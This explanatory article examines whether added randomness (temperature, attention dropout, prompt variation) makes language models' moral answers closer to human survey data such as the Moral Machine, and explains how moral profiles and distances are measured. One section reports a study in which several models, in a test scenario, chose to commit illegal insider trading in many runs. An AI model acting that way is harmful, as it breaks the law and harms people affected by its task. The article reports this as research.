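# Can randomness at inference time make a language model's moral judgements more human-like?

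## What it would mean for a model's moral answers to be human-like

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer a moral question by continuing its text. Since 2023, researchers have given these models moral surveys designed for people and compared their answers with human ones. The models' answers differ from people's in content. They also vary less, since a model asked the same question many times tends to repeat itself, while people disagree with one another. Some researchers have therefore added randomness when the model answers, to see whether its moral choices become more like people's.

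In one dilemma of the kind this research uses, the brakes of a self-driving car fail. If the car continues ahead, it kills two girls, a boy and two women; if it swerves, it kills four elderly women and an elderly man. Suppose 70 out of 100 people would have the car swerve. One model given the same text 100 times, in a fresh conversation each time, might plausibly choose to swerve 98 times and to continue ahead twice.

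Those figures are invented, but real experiments show the same contrast. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model answers to 14 questions about which of two patients should receive a single kidney. Of the human answers, 17.3% went to the patient the majority did not choose. Across eight models, each asked the questions 60 times, that share ranged from 0.2% to 6.2%. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), four models answered each version of three dilemmas 100 times, with settings that allowed their answers to vary by chance. In 52.4% of the 576 combinations of model and version, all 100 answers were the same.

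That last figure means that the answers varied in nearly half of the combinations. GPT-4o gave 100 identical answers in 63.9% of its cases and Mistral Large in only 32.6%. Choices between many and few lives produced complete uniformity more often (70.3%) than choices between young and old (40.1%). Models' answers vary somewhat more when they can pick a point on a scale instead of one of two options. The healthcare questions in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) offered five or seven grades of agreement, and over ten runs the median model gave its most common grade between 63% and 84% of the time, depending on the question. This is still far above the 20% or 14% expected from random guessing.

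### From scores to an answer

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities: raise the number *e* to the power of each score, then divide by the sum of the results. If only two answers are in play, "1" and "2", with scores $l_1$ and $l_2$, the probability of "1" is

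$$p(1) = \frac{e^{l_1}}{e^{l_1}+e^{l_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(l_1-l_2)}}$$

The probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, called the logit gap. Its sign shows which answer is preferred, and its size shows how strongly. A gap of zero gives 50%. A gap of about 0.85 gives 70%, the human split in the invented example, and a gap of about 3.9 gives the model's 98%.

Once the model has assigned probabilities to the possible tokens, the software that runs it has to choose one. Usually it draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so an answer with a 98% probability turns up about 98 times in 100. Greedy decoding instead always takes the most probable token, so the model gives the same answer every time, whether the gap between the options' scores is 3.9 or 0.01 (leaving aside small numerical differences between runs). Identical answers under greedy decoding therefore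 show which option has the higher score, but not how large the gap is.

Researchers obtain the probabilities in two ways. With open models, they can read the scores directly. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, asked for "Case 1" or "Case 2", started the reply with the word "Case", and compared the scores of "1" and "2" as the next token. These two tokens held about 98% of the total probability, so ignoring the others made little difference. Many commercial models do not expose their scores, and a free reply can express the same choice in many wordings. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, dealt with both problems by sampling many replies and sorting them by the action they favour. The share of replies favouring an action estimates the model's probability of choosing it.

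### Where randomness can enter

The obvious place to add randomness is the choice of token. Raising the sampling temperature, a number that divides the model's scores before they become probabilities, makes the probabilities more even, and lowering it makes them less even, but the model's original scores don't change. In a two-way, one-token choice, a higher temperature can bring a 98% preference down towards 50%, but it cannot make the less probable answer the more probable one. The effect on longer replies is less simple, because each token is a new draw and an early one can influence everything after it.

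Randomness can also be added to the computation that produces the scores. A model's attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one. Kwon and colleagues set a small share of these weights to zero at random while the model was answering, a procedure called attention dropout that engineers normally use only in training. This makes the logit gap vary from run to run, and a small gap may change sign.

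The third place is the prompt, the text that the model receives. A researcher can randomly vary the wording, the order of the options or a described persona for each run, and the effect can be very large. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), GPT-4o agreed to pull the lever in the classic trolley problem, killing one person to save several, in 14% of runs with one wording and in 99–100% with two others. With the first wording, it declined to answer in 21% of runs and gave no clear answer in 48%, so the low figure doesn't mean that it mostly refused to pull the lever. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* that, on critical tasks, changing the persona shifted models' choices more than the corresponding differences between people shift human choices. Political personas had the most influence.

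How much a model's answers vary with the prompt depends on what the researcher chose to vary in it. Scherrer and colleagues used six forms of every question, three templates in two orders each, and weighted them equally. They point out that a natural distribution of wordings is hard to establish because it would require a model of how typical users ask. The analyst therefore has to pick a distribution, and a different choice can change the conclusion about what the model prefers. Scherrer and colleagues also separately measured how uncertain the model is when the wording stays fixed and how much its answer changes when the wording changes. A simple count of answers would combine the two, so a model that is certain every time could still look undecided on average because one template yields "yes" and another "no".

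### Three meanings of "human-like"

If one of these methods makes a model's answers more varied, they may or may not be more human-like, depending on the standard of comparison. The literature uses at least three standards.

The loosest standard is that the model has the same average leanings as people over many questions. If people on the whole favour the young over the old to a certain degree, so does the model. A stricter standard compares the distribution of answers on each question, meaning the share of people, or of repeated model answers, that picks each option. The strictest standard requires the same structure of disagreement. The variation has to come from stable individuals who differ from one another, as it largely does in a population where some people consistently put children first and others consistently refuse to rank lives by age.

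A model can easily meet the loosest standard, matching people's average leanings, and miss the next, matching how people split on each question. Suppose ten dilemmas each have younger pedestrians on one side and older ones on the other, and 70 of 100 people spare the younger group in every dilemma. A model spares the younger group every time on seven of the dilemmas and the older group every time on the other three, perhaps because of some detail such as which option came first. Over the whole set, people and model both spare the young 70% of the time, but the model's split is off by 30 percentage points on seven dilemmas and by 70 on the other three.

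If the model were repaired so that every answer was an independent draw with a 70% chance of sparing the younger group, it would match the human distribution on each of the ten dilemmas. Its pattern of answers across dilemmas could still be wrong. If the same 70 of 100 people always spare the young and the other 30 always spare the old, nobody spares the young in one dilemma and the old in another. On any two dilemmas, about 42 of 100 model runs would do so. Across all ten, 70 of the people spare the young every time, compared with only about 3 of 100 runs. The repaired model behaves like one person who cannot make up their mind, which is visible only when answers to different questions are compared.

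People's moral answers vary in two ways. Between-person disagreement arises because different people hold different stable views, and within-person inconsistency arises because one person answers the same question differently on different occasions. Real populations have both, in proportions that researchers can find only by asking the same people the same question more than once. Much of the research on models doesn't do this. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), for instance, uses a survey of 132 people as its human benchmark and treats them as a single "survey respondent" whose probability of choosing an action is the share of people who chose it. This is convenient and harmless for comparing splits, but it represents a divided group as one person who wavers, and readers can easily forget that this person is imaginary.

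Not everyone needs the strictest standard. Dickerson and colleagues respond to the objection that it is unfair to compare repeated answers from one model with answers from many people. They say they are not treating the model as a population. They want to know what happens when many cases go to one system, and they argue that the per-question distribution is the right comparison for that purpose. That seems reasonable for a hospital that consults one model repeatedly. It would not be enough for a researcher who wants simulated survey respondents, because each respondent has to be recognisably the same person from one question to the next.

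### The Moral Machine survey

Most of the experiments with added randomness take their human data from the Moral Machine, a website that an MIT-led group opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw the question "What should the self-driving car do?" above drawings of two outcomes of a brake failure, one in which the car stays on course and one in which it swerves. Each outcome killed one group of one to five characters and spared another. The twenty possible characters included children, elderly people, athletes, executives, homeless people, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Visitors could also press a button to see a written description.

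Each session had thirteen dilemmas, one entirely random and two each on gender, age, fitness, social status, species and number of lives. The site also randomly varied whether sparing a group required the car to swerve, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Awad and colleagues used the answers to compute how much each of these nine attributes changed a character's chance of being spared. The strongest preferences were for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher for young characters than for elderly ones.

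The respondents were self-selected. Most of those who filled in the optional questionnaire were male, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers should not treat the data as the final word on what societies prefer. When they reweighted the American respondents to match census figures, the direction and order of the effects held for everything except the weak preference between passengers and pedestrians. This check gives some support to the American results, but less to those from other countries.

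Visitors also had to choose one of the two outcomes and could not answer "I don't know" or "toss a coin". The site therefore recorded a person who found the options equally bad in the same way as a person with a firm view, which limits what its data can show about human uncertainty. When people in the kidney experiments could choose to flip a coin, they did so across most of the scenarios, whereas the models rarely did.

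Another mismatch is that the models read the dilemmas as text, while most people worked from the drawings. People who opened the written description showed stronger preferences than those who did not. The human average may therefore be somewhat milder than it would have been in a text-only survey, which would make any model look a little more extreme by comparison.

The survey measures average leanings well but is poorly suited to the stricter standards. Each session presented twelve structured dilemmas drawn from about 26 million possibilities. If the site had spread its questions evenly over them, each dilemma would have received fewer than two answers, too few to estimate a per-question distribution. With so many possible dilemmas, hardly anyone saw the same one twice, so the data cannot show how often people contradict themselves. The raw files do link each anonymous user's answers, and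 two dilemmas per attribute give weak evidence of each user's leanings, but the nine averages that researchers compare with models omit this individual information.

### Why randomness looked promising

The first test of language models on these dilemmas suggested that the models were too decisive. Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, rewrote the scenarios as text and put up to 50,000 of them to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Like people, the models generally favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but often more strongly. GPT-4 favoured humans, larger groups and law-abiding pedestrians more strongly than the human average. Takemoto described such choices as more "uncompromising" than the milder human ones, and suggested that they might result from training, which often rewards confident predictions.

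Kwon and colleagues reason that if language models are too confident, reducing that confidence should help. They draw on psychological research on people's hesitation in moral dilemmas and on evidence that models are overconfident, and they deliberately add noise to see whether the models' choices move towards the Moral Machine averages. Later evidence also points to overconfidence. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model verdicts on 1,618 everyday dilemmas from an online forum. The models came close to the human split where people largely agreed, but where people were divided, even the best models often concentrated on a single verdict.

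However, a mild human average need not come from people with mild or hesitant views. If 70 people always follow one rule and 30 always follow the opposite rule, their average is the same as that of 100 people who each follow the first rule 70% of the time. We cannot distinguish these two populations from the Moral Machine averages. Similarly, a strong average shows that a model applies a preference consistently across many scenarios, but not that it would give the same answer to one scenario 100 times. The model in the ten-dilemma example always gave the same answer to each dilemma, and its average matched the human average exactly.

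The premise that models are overconfident is also less general than it sounds. In 2023, Scherrer and colleagues tested 28 models on 680 deliberately ambiguous scenarios and found that most were uncertain. The exceptions, which had clear preferences and strongly agreed with one another, included GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Google's PaLM 2. Some of the differences Takemoto found between models and people were also in the direction of a preference. For example, PaLM 2 leaned slightly towards saving the smaller group. Sampling tokens more randomly would weaken that leaning and so bring the measured preference closer to the human one, but it would not make the model prefer saving more lives.

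## How a moral profile is measured and its distance from the human one

Researchers who test models on the Moral Machine dilemmas usually reduce thousands of answers to a moral profile of nine numbers, one for each attribute in the survey. They then measure the model's profile distance, which is how far its profile is from the human one. Experiments that add randomness are meant to reduce this distance.

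### From a dilemma to a number

A program first generates dilemmas at random within constraints. For an age dilemma on the original website, Awad and colleagues had the program pick a number from one to five and draw that many pairs, each with a younger and an older character of the same sex. The younger characters went to one side and the older to the other, so the groups differed in age but not in size or sex. For a dilemma about the number of lives, the program made two identical groups and added extra characters to one of them. In every dilemma, it also randomised the swerve, the passengers and the crossing signals.

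Takemoto rebuilt this generator for language models, prompted them to reply "Case 1" or "Case 2", and dropped replies that did not clearly pick one. This removed about 5% of the answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and about 20% of those from Llama 2. The profile of a model that often refuses therefore describes only the dilemmas in which it clearly picked a case.

The next step is to code each choice as numbers. In the files released with Takemoto's study, *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models* (2023), every dilemma takes up two rows, one for each group. The "Saved" column holds a 1 for the group that lives and a 0 for the group that dies. This is easy to get backwards because visitors to the original website chose the outcome they wanted by clicking a picture that showed the characters who would be killed.

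The analyst uses these rows to compute an average marginal component effect, or AMCE, for each attribute, which measures how much that attribute changes a group's average probability of being spared. For example, if a respondent spares the younger group in four of five age dilemmas, the "younger" rows hold 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, which average 0.8. The "older" rows hold 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.2. The AMCE for youth is the difference, 0.6.

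A linear regression gives the same result. The analyst fits

$$\text{Saved} = a + b \cdot \text{Young}$$

where Young is 1 for the younger group and 0 for the older one. The best-fitting line has $a = 0.2$, the average for the older groups, and $b = 0.6$, the AMCE. Since one group always lives and the other always dies, a respondent who spares the younger group in a share $p$ of the dilemmas has an AMCE of $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$. Someone who always spares the young scores 1, someone who always spares the old scores −1, and someone who does each half the time scores 0. The human value of 0.49 means that people spared the younger group in roughly three quarters of the age dilemmas.

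If the two are equivalent, the main reason to run a regression is that it makes corrections easy. The website showed dilemmas without crossing signals more often than the others, so Awad and colleagues weighted the rows to correct for this. They also calculated error margins that allow for correlation between one person's answers. Passengers cannot jaywalk, so two attributes needed separate treatment. They compared passengers with pedestrians using only dilemmas without signals, and estimated the effect of obeying the law using only dilemmas in which both groups are on foot and one of them is crossing illegally.

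An AMCE averages over everything else that varied. The figure for age, for example, combines dilemmas in which the young are passengers with ones in which they are crossing the road on a red light. The method also assumes that the order of the two outcomes does not affect the choice. The website swapped left and right at random to guard against such an effect.

### The human profile

Awad and colleagues give exact figures in the text of their supplement for only two of the nine human values, 0.49 for youth and 0.06 for inaction (the car staying on course). The rest appear on a chart. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, a later study (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), quotes rounded values, but not always the same ones: 0.3 or 0.4 for obeying the law, 0.6 or 0.7 for the number of lives, and 0.1 but once 0.3 for gender. On the chart, the number of lives ranks between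 species and youth, so 0.7 is too high, and gender ranks below fitness, so 0.3 is too high. The values below are therefore approximate, except those for youth and inaction.

| Attribute | A positive value means sparing | Human AMCE | Share of dilemmas decided that way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | humans over pets | 0.6 | 80% |
| Number of lives | more over fewer | 0.55 | 78% |
| Age | young over elderly | 0.49 | 75% |
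| Law | lawful over unlawful pedestrians | 0.35 | 68% |
| Social status | higher over lower | 0.3 | 65% |
| Fitness | fit over large | 0.2 | 60% |
| Gender | women over men | 0.1 | 55% |
| Relation to the car | pedestrians over passengers | 0.1 | 55% |
| Intervention | staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

These numbers depend on how the survey paired the groups. The main analysis always set young against old and humans against pets. Awad and colleagues note that if dilemmas with the same group on both sides, such as young against young, were added with equal weight, the effects of species, age, status, fitness and gender would halve, while those of law, intervention and relation to the car would grow. A fair comparison therefore has to give the model the same kinds of pairs that people saw.

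The signs also need checking, because they differ between papers. Awad and colleagues chose directions that make all nine values in the table positive, and Takemoto's first study uses the same directions. In a supplementary table in his 2026 study, however, positive values mean sparing men, sparing passengers and swerving, according to the caption. The difference matters only if the model's profile and the human one follow different conventions. In that case, a model with an AMCE of 0.5 in favour of women appears to be 0.6 away from people when the true gap is 0.4. The mistake would be hard to spot, because the human values for these three attributes are so close to zero that they look plausible with either sign.

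### The distance and the coin-flip baseline

Write $m_k$ for the model's AMCE on attribute $k$ and $h_k$ for the human one. The profile distance is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the two lists:

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9} (m_k - h_k)^2}$$

A distance of zero means all nine averages match. Every attribute has equal weight, so a gap of 0.3 on fitness counts as much as the same gap on species. The gaps are squared, so a single gap of 0.9 adds as much as nine gaps of 0.3.

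The natural baseline for judging a distance is a respondent who ignores the dilemmas and flips a coin. All nine of that respondent's AMCEs are zero, apart from sampling error, which with 10,000 dilemmas typically shifts the distance by only 0.02 or 0.03. The coin-flipper's distance is therefore the length of the human profile. The squares of the values in the table add up to 1.18, which gives a length of 1.09. Given the uncertainty in the rounded values, the true figure could lie anywhere between about 1.05 and 1.2, and 1.1 is a reasonable working value.

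A respondent can agree with the human majority on the attributes that matter most in the survey and still be further from the human profile than the coin-flipper. For example, a respondent who always spares humans over pets, the larger group, the young, the high-status, the fit and women, regardless of the other attributes, sides with the majority every time on those six and has an AMCE of 1 on each. Law, intervention and relation to the car never influence this respondent's choice, so the AMCE on those is 0. The resulting distance is about 1.6, well above the coin-flipper's 1.1. A preference that is too strong adds to the distance, as does one that points the wrong way, which is why noise alone can shorten it.

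### How the distance became a standard score

Takemoto introduced the distance in 2023 to rank the four models in his first study. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were closest to people, and PaLM 2 was furthest. With only four models, the distance mainly summarised a chart that readers could inspect for themselves.

Bin Ahmad and Takemoto applied this distance measure to 52 models and found distances from about 0.6 to 2.0. Larger models tended to be closer to people. The best models were a little over half as far from people as the coin-flip baseline, and the worst were almost twice as far.

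Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to 75 configurations, which include different models, versions of the same model, and the same model with its reasoning mode on or off. They ranged from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), although the sizes of the commercial models are outside estimates. The distance from the human profile fell roughly in proportion to size raised to the power −0.10, so a model ten times larger is typically about 21% closer ($10^{-0.10} \approx 0.79$). Size accounts for about half of the variation between models ($R^2 = 0.50$). Release date explained no further variation once size was taken into account, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, a short period for detecting a trend.

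One of the paper's fitted equations predicts distance from model size alone, allowing for differences between model families. For a typical model, the predicted distance is about 1.4 at one billion parameters, 1.1 at 10 billion and 0.7 at 1,000 billion. It matches the coin-flip baseline at around 10 billion parameters, or somewhere between 5 and 20 billion given the uncertainty in the baseline. Below that size, the average model is further from the human profile than a respondent that answers by coin flip. A model this small could improve its score simply by becoming less consistent, so it would be misleading to describe progress in this range as a gradual approach to human moral judgement.

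Models that wrote out a chain of reasoning before answering had moral profiles closer to the human one than models of the same size that did not, but this advantage shrank as size increased. Taken at face value, the coefficients imply that reasoning shortens the distance by about 30% at one billion parameters and 9% at 100 billion, and that the benefit disappears at around 500 billion. The evidence for this shrinkage is fairly weak (p = 0.024), so the 500 billion figure is only a rough estimate.

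Takemoto suggests that system designers could use the relationship between model size and distance to predict how well a model will align with people, and recommends larger or reasoning models for safety-critical uses. But he acknowledges that nobody has validated the link between a shorter distance and better moral judgement in practice. This is a serious gap in the case for choosing models by this score. He also ran every model with its default sampling settings, which can differ between developers, so some of the differences between models may come from how randomly each one picked its tokens.

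### When the first answer always means the same thing

In the example dilemma in Takemoto (2023), the car continues ahead in Case 1 and swerves in Case 2. If every dilemma followed that order, a model that always answered "Case 1", regardless of the content, would appear to have an extreme preference for inaction.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that the order was indeed fixed. They reran Takemoto's procedure on Llama 2, then changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". With the new labels, the model gave either an invalid answer or, almost every time, "(B)". In a balanced experiment, a respondent who always picks the second option should have AMCEs of zero. Llama 2 instead showed strong preferences, nearly all the reverse of those it showed with the original labels.

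So Oh and Demberg counted how often each option came first. The same action came first in all 24,805 dilemmas they counted for staying versus swerving, and the same group came first in all 24,831 that set passengers against pedestrians. Six more attributes were skewed by about three to one. For example, choosing Case 1 favoured the larger group in 6,256 dilemmas and the smaller group in 2,086. Only the law attribute was balanced. Their table labels Case 1 as "action", but in Takemoto's printed example the car continues in Case 1. This discrepancy makes the direction of the bias uncertain but doesn't affect its size.

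These counts allow a rough estimate of the damage, leaving aside the weights in the regression. Suppose a model always answers "Case 1", and suppose at first that this affects only the intervention attribute. Its AMCE for inaction is 1 where the human value is 0.06, and the other eight are zero. The distance is

$$\sqrt{1.18 - 0.06^2 + (1-0.06)^2} \approx 1.4$$

or 1.5 if Case 1 is really the swerve. The relation to the car is also tied completely to the slot, and including it raises the distance to about 1.8. The six skewed attributes each add an apparent preference of about 0.5 in one direction or the other, which brings the total to about 2.2. This is further from people than the worst of the 52 models in the larger study, and it comes from a respondent with no moral preferences at all.

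This lean towards an answer because of its position or label is called answer-slot bias, and it could explain part of the trend with size. When Oh and Demberg balanced the dilemmas and tested more models, two versions of the small OLMo model chose "Case 2" 99% and 96% of the time. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters was close to even, choosing "Case 1" 46% of the time and "Case 2" 53%. GPT-4 was in between, at 33% and 59%. If slot bias generally weakens as models grow, their distance from the human profile on unbalanced dilemmas would fall even if their moral preferences stayed the same.

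Whether this happened depends on whether the later studies kept the original generator. Takemoto's 2026 paper refers readers to the 2023 one for how it generated scenarios. It cites Oh and Demberg to note that different prompts might change the numbers, but predicts that the trend would keep the same direction. That may well be right, and running the same 75 configurations on balanced dilemmas would test it.

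Balancing removes the false preferences, but it does not make a slot-biased model's answers informative. A model that always answers "Case 2" on balanced dilemmas spares the young and the old equally often, and likewise for every other attribute. Its AMCEs are therefore all zero, and its distance is 1.1, the same as the coin-flipping model's. The share of answers in each slot distinguishes the two models, so a study that reports a distance should also report that share.

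### Changes in wording

Oh and Demberg also checked whether models gave the same answer when only the format of a dilemma changed. They tested eight variants with each of the two sets of labels, for 16 formats in total. The variants included swapping the labels or the order of the two cases, changing the punctuation between the instructions and the dilemma, and turning the final instruction into a question. Llama 3.1 70B was the most stable of the four models, but it gave the same answer in all 16 formats for only 12.6% of the dilemmas. The figure was 1.3% for Llama 3 8B, 0.01% for a 7B Mistral model, and zero for Llama 2.

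Those figures somewhat overstate the models' sensitivity to format. Oh and Demberg sampled the answers at a temperature of 0.6, so some answers would probably have changed even if they had repeated the same prompt. Requiring sixteen identical answers is also strict, because a model that chose one option with a probability of 95% in every format would give them only 44% of the time. Comparisons of two formats at a time are easier to interpret. For Llama 3.1 70B, swapping the order of the cases changed 19% of the answers, replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with letters changed 20%, and swapping the two labels changed 37%.

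Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the capability for moral reasoning in these dilemmas. They cite a control test in which one of the two options killed nobody. The models usually chose correctly across formats, so they could follow the instructions and understand the situation. But the results also fit a less sweeping explanation. The smaller the logit gap between two options, the more easily a change to the prompt can reverse the answer. Llama 3.1 70B was most consistent in saving more lives and in saving humans over pets, which are also the two strongest preferences in the human profile. On this view, the model has some stable preferences, but formatting largely determines its answers on attributes such as fitness and gender.

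Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, designed their test to avoid these problems. They presented each of 460 dilemmas in both orders and in 107 languages, for a total of 98,440 prompts. They had noticed that models reacted to the word "swerving", so they replaced the two driving manoeuvres with a plain list of who could be saved. As a result, the test measures only six of the nine attributes, leaving out law, intervention and relation to the car.

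Jin and colleagues also record each preference as a share between 0 and 1, whereas an AMCE is the difference between two shares. Sparing the young in 75% of dilemmas counts as 0.75 on their scale and as 0.5 in an AMCE (0.75 minus 0.25). For the same answers on the same attributes, a distance calculated from shares is therefore half as long as one calculated from AMCEs, and the coin-flip baseline is also halved.

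## Sampling temperature and the spread of moral answers

The easiest way to make a model's moral answers more varied is to raise the sampling temperature. This requires no retraining or access to the model's internals, and many commercial services let users change the setting. When the model chooses between two one-token answers, a short formula gives the exact effect of changing the temperature.

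### Two answers and one setting

Let $g$ be the logit gap, the score of one answer minus the score of the other. The temperature $T$ divides both scores and therefore divides the gap, so the probability of the first answer becomes

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g/T}}$$

At T = 1, the model samples answers from its unaltered probabilities. As T falls towards 0, the probability of the preferred answer rises towards 100%, which is greedy decoding in the limit. As T grows, the probability of each of the two answers approaches 50%.

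Suppose the gap between the two answers' logits is 6. At T = 1, the model gives its preferred answer 99.8% of the time, and at T = 2 it still does so 95% of the time. To match people who split 80/20 on the question, the gap divided by the temperature must equal the natural logarithm of 80/20, about 1.39, which requires a temperature of about 4.3. OpenAI's interface has allowed values up to 2 and Anthropic's up to 1, so users of those services could not set it that high.

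A researcher with an open model could set T to 4.3, but the setting would apply to every other question as well. If the logits of two answers differed by 1, the probability of the preferred answer would fall from 73% at T = 1 to 56%.

| Logit gap | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.8% | 95% | 80% |
| 3 | 95% | 82% | 67% |
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 56% |
| −2 | 12% | 27% | 39% |

If each row were a different question and 80% of people chose the first answer on all of them, the question with a gap of 6 would need a temperature of 4.3 to match them, and the one with a gap of 3 would need about 2.2. The question with a gap of 1 would need about 0.7, because the model favours the first answer less strongly than people do. A single temperature can match people on every question only if the model is overconfident by the same factor on all of them.

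In the last row, the model is more likely to give the answer that most people reject. Raising the temperature moves its probability of giving the majority's answer towards 50% but never past it. The error still shrinks, from 68 percentage points at T = 1 to 41 at T = 4.3, so a score based on closeness to the human split will improve even though the model is still more likely to give the minority's answer.

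### When the model reasons before its verdict

A model that writes out its reasoning makes hundreds of random draws before it reaches a verdict, and the temperature affects all of them. The reasoning it has already written often determines the verdict. After three paragraphs in favour of honesty, "tell her" may be so much more probable than "say nothing" that no ordinary temperature would change the final choice. Most of the variation in verdicts comes from which argument the model happened to write.

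This can produce results that the two-answer formula rules out. Suppose a model has to decide whether to report a friend's tax fraud. At T = 1, it begins with the law in 40% of runs, with loyalty in 35% and with the friend's children in 25%. It reports the friend whenever it begins with the law, and never otherwise. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable opening, which is the law, so the model reports the friend in 100% of runs. At T = 1, it does so in only 40%, so the change in temperature reverses the majority verdict.

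Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, ran an insider-trading scenario on seven models, 300 times at each of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, and counted how often the model broke the law by trading on inside information. DeepSeek V3.1 did so in 5.3% of runs at T = 0 and 53.3% at T = 0.6, but its rate fell again at higher temperatures. Under the two-answer formula, a rate that starts below 50% can only rise towards 50% as temperature increases. Having many possible lines of reasoning can explain the rise and fall, because the second most probable line gains probability at first, then loses it to the many less probable ones.

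Qwen3 235B broke the law in 1.7% of runs at T = 0 and about 30% at T = 0.7 and above, with more than half of the rise below T = 0.3. Mistral Small 3.2 broke it in 59% to 76% of runs at every temperature, slightly less often as the temperature rose. There is no human survey to compare these rates with, so it is unclear whether a higher temperature made any model more human-like. But the setting can change what a model usually does, as well as how much its answers vary. A developer who tested DeepSeek at T = 0 and released it at T = 0.6 would have underestimated how often it broke the law by a factor of ten.

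The models were also not fully repeatable at T = 0. For DeepSeek, 16 of 300 runs (5.3%) ended differently from the others, probably because small numerical differences changed a close choice early in some replies.

Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never traded illegally at any temperature. Libert and colleagues note that these models may have firm dispositions or may have learned to recognise this scenario, which other researchers had already published. The temperature setting may also have had no effect on GPT-5, because OpenAI's reasoning models, including o1, o3-mini and GPT-5, have ordinarily accepted only the default of 1. Anthropic has also not let users change the temperature while Claude's extended thinking is on. Users of many reasoning models therefore cannot add randomness by changing the temperature.

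### Real dilemmas with human votes

The most direct test of temperature against human moral disagreement is in the appendix of the forum study by Russo and colleagues. On the forum, people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. To stop models from recalling the posts, the researchers had GPT-4o mini retell each one in neutral terms. They kept only the 1,618 dilemmas (7.2%) that the same model never identified as coming from the forum in three attempts. The retelling also removed a bias found on the original posts, where models sided with the narrator too often when nearly all the human commenters were against the narrator.

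Each dilemma has about 32 human verdicts on average. For each dilemma, the researchers asked each model for a verdict of "acceptable" or "unacceptable" as many times as there were human verdicts. The score is the absolute difference between the share of people and the share of runs that chose "acceptable", averaged over the dilemmas, so lower is better. If 60% of people and 90% of runs find an action acceptable, that dilemma scores 0.30. The prompt requires the verdict before the rationale, so the simple formula should be a fair guide for models without hidden reasoning.

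| Model | T = 0 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| o3-mini | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Mistral Large | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| DBRX Instruct | 0.38 | 0.34 |

All ten models scored better at T = 1 than at T = 0, by 0.06 on average, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 gained the most. It is unclear what differed between the T = 0 and T = 1 results for o1 and o3-mini, because those models have normally not accepted a temperature of 0. The overall result doesn't depend on these two, since the other eight also scored better at T = 1.

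The dilemmas are spread almost evenly across five bands of consensus, from 50–60% agreement to 90–100%, so the average majority is about 75%. For comparison, a judge who answered 50/50 on every dilemma would be off by about 25 points on average and score 0.25. A judge who always gave the majority's verdict would score about the same, because the error would be the size of the minority, which also averages 25 points. Even a model with exactly the right probabilities would score about 0.08 rather than zero, because 32 people and 32 runs are both small samples.

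At T = 1, seven of the ten models did worse than a coin flip, GPT-4o mini tied with it, and o1 and o3-mini did slightly better. At T = 0, no model scored as low as 0.25, so all of them sided with the minority fairly often. Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 0.41, which is what we would expect if it sided with the minority on about a third of the dilemmas and those mistakes were spread evenly across the levels of consensus.

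The improvement is weaker evidence of better moral understanding because any movement towards 50/50 lowers the error of a model on the wrong side of 50/50, as in the last row of the table of gaps. If the researchers had restricted the models to the two verdicts and raised the temperature without limit, every model's score would have approached 0.25. Seven of the ten would have improved on their T = 1 results, even though their verdicts would no longer have depended on the dilemmas.

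The comparison also covers only part of the temperature range. T = 1 leaves a model's probabilities unchanged, so the test shows that ordinary sampling beats greedy decoding, but it doesn't directly measure the effect of adding more randomness than usual. In the 2025 version of the paper, Russo and colleagues say they tried both settings and reported T = 1 in the main results because it did better.

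Even at T = 1, the match with people's judgements worsened steadily as human consensus fell. Where people split about evenly, the GPT models were off by about 34 percentage points. A model would have that error if it gave the same verdict in 84% of runs while people split 50/50. Flipping a coin would match people closely on these dilemmas, but it would be off by about 45 points on those where people nearly all agreed.

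A higher temperature would therefore probably help on dilemmas where people disagree and hurt on those where they agree. The average score could rise or fall, depending on how many of each the dataset contains. Russo and colleagues got a much larger improvement on dilemmas where people disagree by sampling a different set of values for each run, which can change the model's most common verdict as well as make it less dominant.

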